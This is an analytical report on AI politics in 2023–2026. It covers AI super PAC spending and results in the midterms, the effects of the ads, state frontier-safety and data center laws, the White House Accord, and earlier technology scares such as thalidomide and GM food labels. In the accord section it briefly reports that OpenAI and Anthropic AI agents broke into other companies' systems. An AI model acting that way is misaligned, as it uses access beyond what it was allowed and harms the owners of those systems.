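| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques won the primary, lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won both |

In November, Public First's side won two of these races and lost one, while Leading the Future's side lost both of its own. These results are far too few to rank the networks, especially since the spending in three of the five cases was on primaries, which the candidate won. Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, did worse. White calls it a conservative AI group and lists it as having backed losing Republicans in the Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate races.

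### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can get an excellent win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Sledge describes the new corporate super PACs as modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that punishes candidates who favor strict rules and rewards its friends in both parties. After the midterms Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted its races by how close they were expected to be:

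| Fairshake's races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All races White sorted | 84 of 92 | 91% |
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive primaries and general elections | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The first row is almost no evidence of Fairshake's influence, because the outcomes of four-fifths of those races were never in doubt. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost.

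Leading the Future's general election spending went to similar places, so any overall win rate it advertises should be read the same way. White's election-night page, *Election results*, shows that a count of wins can also hide how much money went to losing races. In the primaries for 88 seats, crypto and AI groups together achieved their aim in 80, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was on the winning side, because they spent more on average in the races they lost.

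Excluding safe seats makes a group's win rate a better measure of its effectiveness, but the rate still doesn't separate the effect of the group's money from luck. Crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive November races to be called, and in all nine they had backed a Republican. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) notes that Democrats did a bit more than four points better nationally than the polls suggested. A group that backed Republicans chosen at random in toss-up races would have lost most of them too. To judge whether the money helped, an analyst would have to compare each candidate with similar candidates of the same party who got none.

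Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, so Public First's own Republicans also did badly.

### What the ads said

The two AI networks mostly ran ads about subjects other than AI. Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future paid for both Think Big's praise of Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA," and American Mission's description of Gober as a "MAGA warrior." Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, where their ads presented Donald Trump as an asset or a threat depending on the audience.

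An industry group has an obvious reason to avoid mentioning AI, since voters distrust it and the group only needs its candidate to win. Public First's silence about AI is more surprising, because polls favor its side. Its strategists may have thought that other messages would win more votes, which fits the low priority voters gave AI. Many voters who saw the ads had no idea that AI was involved, so it is hard to treat the networks' wins and losses as voters' judgments of AI policy.

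Other groups did put AI in their ads. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, attacked candidates of both parties over AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California, according to Curi. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. One campaign ad in Montana featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, which seems to have been unusual.

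Most of the Democratic advertising was about money, in line with the party's guidance to outside groups, which put the tax breaks for data center developers at $80 billion. AI and technology was the sixth-largest topic in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime and public safety, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The largest count of such ads comes from the advocacy group Tech Oversight, whose *The AI Election* (2026) found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and October, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. It cites estimates that these ads cost $60 million. The search terms included "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," but not "AI" or "artificial intelligence." The search could therefore have missed an ad that called only for safety tests on powerful models, but would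 have counted one about a power bill and a data center. The group names higher living costs and corruption as the most common themes.

The $60 million spent on these ads was also only roughly half of one percent of all political advertising, which Koltai reports had passed $11 billion by late October. Tech Oversight thinks it undercounted because it couldn't search streaming television, but the share would be under 2% even if the true figure were three times as high.

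Republicans also used the issue. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. From January to early September, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers, according to an NPR analysis of ad data reported in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

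### Whether the messages won votes

Tech Oversight argues that the ads must work, because campaigns poll and test a message before spending heavily on it, and more than 130 campaigns reached the same conclusion. Campaigns do test messages, but these conclusions were not independent, because many of the campaigns belonged to one party, read the same committee guidance and hired from the same pool of consultants. Egan writes in *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns* that Democratic operatives had been looking for a villain besides Trump since 2025 and had already tried Elon Musk and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Egan called data centers "a risky issue" for the party.

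A randomized test offers better evidence. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against federal preemption. They told each person about one hypothetical candidate, with a randomly chosen party and one of three positions, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate:

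- Making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties.
- Limiting state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, among voters of both parties, but not in other states.
- Speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers put off Democratic voters, while Republicans nationally were close to neutral.

Respondents were randomly assigned the position they heard, so differences between their answers show which positions voters prefer, but not how many votes each would win, because many people who like a candidate's position would have voted for that candidate anyway. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt." Their respondents also heard a single position with no reply from the other side, which rarely happens in the month before an election.

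Experiments with real campaign ads usually find little effect. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. Both attack ads and positive ads barely changed people's opinions of the candidates or how they planned to vote. Kalla and Broockman reviewed field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on general election votes was zero.

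Two exceptions may apply to AI. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose, and the AI networks spent most of their money there. They also found some persuasion when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might care. A Republican who had recruited data centers to a state where they were unpopular might be such a candidate. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown's ads called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," and Brown won by about five points, according to Lundry. But Brown was a well-known former senator running in a very good year for Democrats.

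Results from the actual election conflict. Dave Vorland found that Democrats who featured data centers did worse than those who didn't, and Christian Britschgi acknowledged the same pattern in Reason. One obvious explanation is that weaker candidates chose the issue. In February 2026, *Underdog Democrats lean into data center concerns* (Cama, Davidson and Fertig, 2026) already described underdogs taking it up.

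Tech Oversight's figures show the same tendency. About half of the Democratic incumbents whom the party considered vulnerable used technology messages, compared with 74% of the candidates trying to win Republican seats. The following example uses those rates, and assumes that 90% of incumbents and 50% of challengers win whatever their ads say:

| | Used the message | Won | Didn't use it | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
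| 100 incumbents | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 100 challengers | 74 | 37 | 26 | 13 |
| **All 200** | **124** | **82 (66%)** | **76** | **58 (76%)** |

Candidates who used the message won ten percentage points less often, although it had no effect on anyone. Comparing candidates with the usual vote in their districts can reduce this problem, but incumbents, unlike challengers, tend to beat that benchmark. Local conditions could also distort the comparison. Allen and Baustin reported in *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (2026) that developers were building more than 200 data centers in dozens of competitive House districts, so Democrats who raised the issue may have faced more construction workers and local officials who wanted the projects.

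Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Vorland's. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning were boosters. But it doesn't compare the losers with Republicans who kept similar seats. If 13 of every 15 Republicans in close races were boosters, then boosters were no more likely to lose than the others. Newsweek also counts three of five defeated Republican senators as evidence, though only two had booster scores. It included the third, Graham, because of the AI money behind her.

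There is no good evidence that ads about AI or data centers moved more than a small share of voters in 2026, though a small effect on votes is possible. The randomized evidence suggests that liability for harming children is a safer message than most, and that opposing state AI laws can reduce support for a Republican even in conservative states.

### What politicians became afraid to support

An industry group can win few races and still influence policy by frightening legislators elsewhere. Suppose a House member thinks that supporting an AI testing bill would gain her 0.3 points at the next election, and that an attack by a super PAC would lose her 3 points. If she puts the chance of an attack at 5%, her expected loss is 0.15 points (0.05 × 3), so she supports the bill. If she sees $8.1 million spent against Bores and raises her estimate to 20%, her expected loss becomes 0.6 points, and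 she drops the bill. The group has changed her position without spending anything in her district, and its win rate doesn't include that effect.

If she instead sees well-funded candidates lose in November and decides that she would lose only 1 point from an attack, her expected loss falls to 0.2 points and she can support the bill again. This is why White thinks Fairshake's losses matter beyond the seats involved. Fairshake took credit for ending Sherrod Brown's Senate career in 2024, but he won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning.

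In February, Transformer predicted that if Bores lost, other Democrats would become more fearful of AI regulation. He lost, but there is little public sign of that fear. Dozens of Democrats attacked technology companies in their ads that fall. Bores thought that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Some candidates attacked their opponents for having the industry's support. For example, an ad in Tech Oversight's collection attacks Buckhout for her help from an AI super PAC.

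The industry's donors may have been the ones deterred. Sledge thinks Leading the Future retreated from close races because it had realized how unpopular AI was. Or it may have been following Fairshake's habit of rewarding likely winners, although Fairshake also spent heavily in Ohio. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still finished the cycle with just over $20 million, and the safe-seat winners it helped will vote on AI bills.

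Deterrence is hard to measure, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record. The clearest evidence concerns data centers, where politicians changed their positions in public. By August, candidates in both parties were "racing to distance themselves" from projects their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). A memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee that month reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." These politicians acted before anyone had voted, so their fear didn't depend on whether the ads worked. The election results probably added to that fear, since Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations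 ahead* (2026).

Far fewer candidates took firm positions on AI models. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, wants to create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Manny Rutinel, who unseated Evans in Colorado, had sponsored an AI bill as a state legislator. Their victories show that a candidate can take such positions and win, at least in a strong Democratic year.

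## Whether AI rules followed public opinion from 2023 to 2026

Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation in 2024, two years before candidates began advertising heavily on the subject. The AI rules made since then therefore show how politicians treated public opinion both when few voters were paying attention to AI and when many were.

A rule that matches majority opinion may still have another cause. Support for regulation stayed high throughout the period, so it can't explain why one bill became law and a similar one didn't. Better evidence that opinion influenced policy would be a change in opinion shortly before a change in policy, or a politician who dropped a position because voters disliked it. The reasons politicians give in public are weaker evidence, since few will say that they followed a poll or a donor.

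Federal rules on AI models came mostly from the president. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress passed no general AI law, so most of the important disputes were over state laws or whether states could regulate AI at all.

### California's veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving very large AI models, such as major cyberattacks. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to California's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state Assembly passed the bill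 41 to 9 in August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a high-profile AI bill on September 29, 2024. In a YouGov poll that month, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, but almost nobody based their 2024 vote on AI. Most of the organized pressure came from the bill's opponents. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it. The Chamber of Commerce also urged a veto.

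Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but did not mention what Californians wanted.

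In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Newsom's objection to regulating by size also looks weaker because the law he signed a year later singled out the largest developers too. His concern for California's AI industry better explains the veto, and CalChamber expressed the same concern in its statement thanking him. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, so he was willing to regulate AI when the targets were narrower.

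### The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium that would have overridden state AI regulation, a popular kind of law. In an AI Policy Institute poll a year later, few voters wanted to bar states from making AI rules. But few people were following the dispute in 2025, and the moratorium was one provision in a large tax and spending bill.

Technology lobbyists wanted federal law to override as many state AI rules as possible, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption. But a proposed moratorium on state AI laws steadily lost support among state officials, lawmakers and advocacy groups, News From The States reported. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but their deal collapsed, and Blackburn then joined Democrat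 Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

The senators who led the effort to remove the state AI moratorium talked about protecting people from specific harms. Blackburn cited her work with parents, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Cantwell defended state laws targeting robocalls and deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

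The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates how much senators agreed. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, who had spent weeks trying to save a version of it, voted to remove it. By then it was probably going to fail, and its supporters had little to gain from defending it on the record.

The close vote on the budget bill does more than the polls to explain why the Senate dropped the moratorium. Republicans passed the bill by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking a tie (*Inside Privacy's Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, for Now*), so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservative Republicans had been uncomfortable voting for a bill that contained the moratorium, which gave party leaders a strong reason to drop it. Public opinion probably helped indirectly, because senators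 would rather not have to explain a vote against laws that protect children.

### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act became weaker

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. The American Prospect reported that OpenAI and other technology companies helped weaken the bill.

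Public opinion can't easily explain why Newsom vetoed the earlier bill but signed SB 53. Americans were no more alarmed by the time he signed it, and in Gallup's polls the share who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen since 2023. The bill's contents and the companies' positions had changed much more than public opinion. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom said the law protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive.

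In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had stricter terms than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with a near copy of SB 53, according to City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine. Legislators resisted and won some concessions, including a new state office to receive reports on safety incidents. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that they amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

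| | Bill the legislature passed | Law after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Safety plan | A detailed protocol | A framework describing the developer's general approach |
| Largest fines | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
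| Test for the strictest duties | Computing costs | Revenue |

eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes fierce lobbying over these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law Hochul agreed to sign, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported. Lower fines matter to such companies less than they might seem to, since even $30 million is small beside the cost of training a frontier model. Losing the release ban matters more, because it would have let the state challenge the decision to release a dangerous model.

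Hochul's spokesperson told Axios that New York was acting because the federal government wasn't, with "common-sense laws to protect children, families, and consumers." That description doesn't fit a law about catastrophic risk well, but it suggests which worries her office thought voters shared. Public concern may have made it harder for Hochul to veto the bill outright, but she still rewrote most of it, and few voters could have noticed the changes.

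### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, which targeted state AI laws, went against public opinion. In a Navigator Research poll that month, 60% of respondents wanted more AI regulation, although only about 7% put AI among their top five issues. Congress had already failed twice to preempt state AI laws, first in the budget bill and then in a defense bill, so Trump used his existing powers.

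The order created a task force to sue over state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome." It also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). According to Hayden, the administration said that conflicting state laws threatened innovation and national security, and complained about "woke" laws in Democratic states. Apart from the complaint about wokeness, the industry made the same arguments for a single national rulebook.

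But the order left state laws on child safety and data center infrastructure off the list of laws to preempt. These were the two subjects on which voters in both parties were most likely to notice federal interference. Public opinion seems to have limited the order without preventing it, though Trump's advisers may also have had legal reasons for the exemptions.

The order did not stop states from legislating. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were "increasingly" regulating AI, but Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29, though ten of the remaining states were still in session.

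Brennen found no clear sign that the threats made states with more broadband money at stake hold back from passing AI laws. States that had passed no AI law did have more at stake on average, $921 million against $742 million for the rest, but California was among them only because its session was still running. Moving California to the other group reverses the gap, to $780 million for states without an AI law and $874 million for states with one. States under full Republican control were only slightly less likely to have passed AI laws than those under full Democratic control, at about 61% compared with 69%.

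### Limits on data centers

Data centers offer the best evidence that officials followed the public. Opposition to local projects grew during 2026, and far more local governments adopted moratoriums than a year earlier. Developers lost in many places even though they had money, construction jobs to offer and the president's support.

State legislatures also changed direction. Brennen writes that for 15 years their data center laws had done little except grant tax breaks. In 2026, Oklahoma required electric companies to charge large users for the costs of serving them, Alabama set up a review of large power contracts, and Idaho limited where data centers could buy cooling water. Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks. Several of these states are conservative and had little obvious reason to offend an industry Trump favored.

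The stated purposes of these rules closely match residents' complaints. The Oklahoma law, for example, is meant to protect other customers from higher bills. Regulators might have changed electricity prices without public pressure, since a utility can be left with expensive equipment if a few enormous customers depart. But that risk would not explain why governors of both parties publicly abandoned projects they had tried to attract.

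Public opposition didn't always prevail. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Hochul had rewritten New York's AI safety bill, but she paused state environmental permits for large data centers. The contrast suggests she was more willing to resist an industry when the issue was visible to voters, although a temporary pause is also easier to reverse than a law.

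### The White House Accord

By September 2026, some polls showed overwhelming public support for safety rules, and AI was becoming a higher priority. On September 29, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord instead of supporting a law. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check that the controls worked, hire outside auditors, and have board committees review the results.

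Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." According to its text, turning the steps into law might eventually make sense, but Trump promised the same day not to support guardrails or other limits (*Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. For instance, leading developers had agreed to outside security testing in voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023.

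The accord had no dates until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
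| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The pledges also remain voluntary.

The companies' own safety failures probably explain the accord better than long-standing public opinion does. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. These incidents were recent, whereas most people had wanted more regulation for years without getting a comparable agreement from Trump.

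Politics still mattered. The Associated Press described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that companies were already preparing for a Democratic Congress. A voluntary agreement let Trump and the companies respond to public concern before the election while avoiding a binding rule. It did not satisfy voters, as most people still wanted more regulation in October, though many may never have heard of the agreement.

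### Whether rules on nearer harms moved faster

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. They introduced 634 in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 became law (MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*). The share that became law fell from 16% to 12%, so the number of laws grew only because legislators introduced more bills.

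Many of these laws barely regulate companies. Hayden examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, set rules specifically for companies or others that develop or use AI. Another 43 were budget measures that funded things like university programs and worker training. Measuring regulation by the number of laws would give a grant for AI education the same weight as a ban on dangerous models.

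Counts for particular subjects are more useful. Deepfakes alone accounted for 67 of the 144 laws in 2025. They were also the subject of a rare federal success, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Brennen's counts allow a comparison of other subjects:

| State laws | All of 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
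| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Data centers | 37 | 28 |
| Frontier AI safety | 2 | 1* |
| All AI laws, excluding data centers | 159 | 109 |

\* Illinois legislators had passed this bill by July, and it later became law.

Chatbot rules spread fastest. Most of the new laws require warnings that a chatbot isn't human and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Eight of the 14 came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. The total for data center laws understates how much policy changed, because many earlier laws gave developers tax breaks while many of the new ones restrict them.

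Rules on frontier AI moved more slowly than rules on chatbots, mainly because legislators introduced fewer frontier bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classified about six of 210 bills in 2025 as frontier bills and eight as chatbot bills. In 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills but only a handful on frontier AI. At most 14% of the chatbot bills had passed by July, close to the 12% for all AI bills in 2025, so chatbot bills were not unusually easy to pass.

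Safety checks on powerful AI are also very popular, so public support alone doesn't explain this preference. Chatbots have identifiable victims, including teenagers whose families have sued the companies, and parents can understand the proposed rule without knowing how developers train a model. Legislators can also extend existing laws on fraud, privacy or sexual images. The federal order gave them another reason to choose child safety, although Brennen thinks the subject would have drawn attention without it.

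Frontier laws also have a wider reach than their number suggests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reported that three states had frontier safety laws by October. Most leading American developers sell their models nationwide, so a law in California can affect users in every state. The three laws therefore covered a much larger part of the industry than three local data center bans would. A 20th state that copied SB 53 would add little, but a state without a deepfake law may be unable to punish someone who makes a fake sexual image of a resident.

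States could also weaken rules on near-term harms. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, postponed it, and sharply reduced its scope in 2026. By then, according to Brennen, such laws had almost disappeared from state agendas. Discrimination affects people now, but the law placed broad duties on many businesses and had no comparable support in both parties.

### Where public opinion explains the outcome

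The cases below include two attempts to limit regulation, so a blocked rule can be a victory for people who want AI laws:

| Case | Outcome | Main harm addressed | Matched majority opinion? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Rule blocked | Catastrophe from frontier AI | No | Governor and industry opposition |
| Federal moratorium on state laws | Rule blocked | Many, including deepfakes and harm to children | Yes | Republicans' narrow majority |
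| SB 53 | Weakened rule | Catastrophe from frontier AI | Partly | Governor and companies' acceptance |
| RAISE Act | Weakened rule | Catastrophe from frontier AI | Partly | Governor and lobbying |
| December 2025 order | Binding rule for federal agencies | None; it targeted state AI rules | No | President and industry's aims |
| Data center limits | Binding rules in many places | Power bills, water and land use | Yes | Public opposition |
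| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Loss of control and misuse | Partly | Incidents and election pressure |

Public opinion is the best explanation for only one of the seven outcomes, the limits on data centers. It probably helped defeat the moratorium and bring about the accord, but governors, party leaders, companies and incidents explain more about the other six outcomes. They also explain more about the contents of the two weakened laws, which companies and governors negotiated in detail.

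This count could understate the public's influence. Voters may have influenced which bills legislators proposed, and companies may have accepted SB 53 because they feared that continued public concern would lead to harsher rules. Those effects would be hard to see in the final negotiations. The public may also have mattered more in 2026 because AI had become more salient, but data centers differ from frontier AI in too many other ways for a comparison of the two to show whether this is true.

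In Illinois, strong AI rules did not simply follow public alarm. Before the insiders' warnings of summer 2026, legislators there passed a new law requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers, a safeguard that California had dropped. California followed with its own legislation on independent audits, which Newsom had signed by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Legislators in both states already had a tested model to build on, so they could add an audit requirement without first persuading the public to care about it.

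## What happened after earlier technology scares

AI rules have existed for only about three years, and many of the disputes over them are unresolved. The outcomes of older technology scares are easier to judge. Of six American scares, from a drug scandal in 1962 to the misuse of Facebook data in 2018, two led to a federal law written in response. After the other four, new rules came mainly from agencies, states and cities.

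### A drug scandal and a food label

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1956, and many women took it for morning sickness. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to rare and severe birth defects, such as hands growing directly from the shoulders. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it without better safety data. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, traces about ten of the American cases to a so-called trial in which more than 1,000 doctors received the drug.

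Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959, mainly over their prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In April 1962 the cardiologist Helen Taussig told FDA staff about the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and she later told Congress, but the press published only a couple of reports. Then Kefauver's staff leaked the story of FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug to The Washington Post, which put it on the front page in July. Both houses passed a revised bill unanimously on October 2, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

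Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited that year's drug law to "the national shock over the thalidomide disaster" rather than to Kefauver's three years of work. The shock explains the timing, but officials had known about the birth defects for months, and the story became a national scandal only when Kefauver, who needed support for his bill, gave it to a newspaper.

Polls from the time provide little evidence of public opinion on drug rules. In August 1962, Gallup asked about Sherri Finkbine, an Arizona television host who had taken thalidomide while pregnant and traveled to Sweden for an abortion. 52% thought she had done the right thing (Gallup 2018). Congress seems to have acted because it expected public anger. According to Time, congressional leaders heard public anguish and "feared that it would turn into a roar of indignation."

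The law also did not closely match the scandal. Its most important provision required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so that requirement would not have stopped it, and Kelsey had already stopped it under the old safety law. The Cato Institute (2024) therefore calls it a myth that Congress changed the rules mainly to prevent more safety problems. That goes a little too far, since the law also required animal tests before human trials and gave the FDA more control over trials like the one that had harmed American babies. Congress largely dropped Kefauver's original complaint about prices, and Time thought the law might even raise some prices by a few cents.

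The early parts of this pattern are already present for AI. Legislators have bills ready, several states have working laws, and insiders have warned of the risks. But AI lacks an agency that can refuse to approve a product, and its injuries are harder to trace. Doctors could link thalidomide to a birth defect so rare that clusters of it stood out. Families who blame a chatbot for a teenager's suicide have to show that the death would not have happened without it, despite the many other possible causes.

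No disaster preceded the federal law on labeling genetically modified (GM) food. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% of respondents supported labels, but few people raised the subject unprompted. When researchers at Rutgers University asked Americans that year what else they would like to see on food labels, only 7% mentioned GM ingredients, though 73% said yes when asked directly whether GM labels should be mandatory. California voters narrowly rejected a labeling measure in 2012 after food and seed companies spent heavily against it, and Oregon voters rejected another in 2014 by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

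Vermont's legislature passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law* (Gerrard, 2016) reports that the law took effect on July 1, 2016, and was the only one of its kind in force. Food companies had fought to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A national manufacturer now had to print separate packages for a state of about 625,000 people, stop selling there or change its labels everywhere. The House passed a bill to block state labeling laws in 2015, but it stalled in the Senate. A compromise passed the House on July 14, 2016, and President Obama signed it on July 29.

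The 2016 compromise on GM food labeling gave advocates a national requirement, but a weaker one than companies had faced in Vermont. It overrides any state labeling rule that is not identical to the federal one, according to National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* (2016). Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–216* (2016), most foods containing meat need a disclosure only if their main ingredient is something else, so a stew that is mostly beef can contain GM corn without disclosing it. Companies may also put the information behind a digital link. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Labeling Flying Pig Bacon and Not Much Else (For Now)* (2016) noted that the federal law tended to exclude foods, unlike the state bills, which had tended to include them. Labels did not become mandatory until 2022.

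Vermont's law had four weeks to mature, a problem the state's lawyers had partly foreseen. In testimony to a House committee, Daloz (2015) argued that states develop and test policies that the country later adopts, provided the policies have time to mature.

The dispute over state AI laws resembles the food label dispute more than any of the others. In both, companies complain about a patchwork of state laws, and the rules have broad support from people who rarely bring them up. Congress could settle most of the food label dispute by choosing a single national design, but an AI law covers testing, security, liability and incident reports, and the two sides can disagree about each.

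### Near-unanimous opinion and no federal law

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had produced Dolly, a clone of an adult sheep. President Clinton soon barred federal funding for human cloning, but privately funded laboratories could still attempt it. In Gallup's 2001 survey of moral attitudes, about nine in ten Americans called human cloning morally wrong. Religious organizations and public interest groups demanded federal regulation, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* (2001).

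A second scare followed in January 1998, when a Chicago scientist named Richard Seed said he intended to clone a human being and had eight volunteers. Within about a month, members of Congress introduced six more bills to prohibit cloning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloning*. On February 11, an attempt to bring one of them up in the Senate failed by 42 votes to 54.

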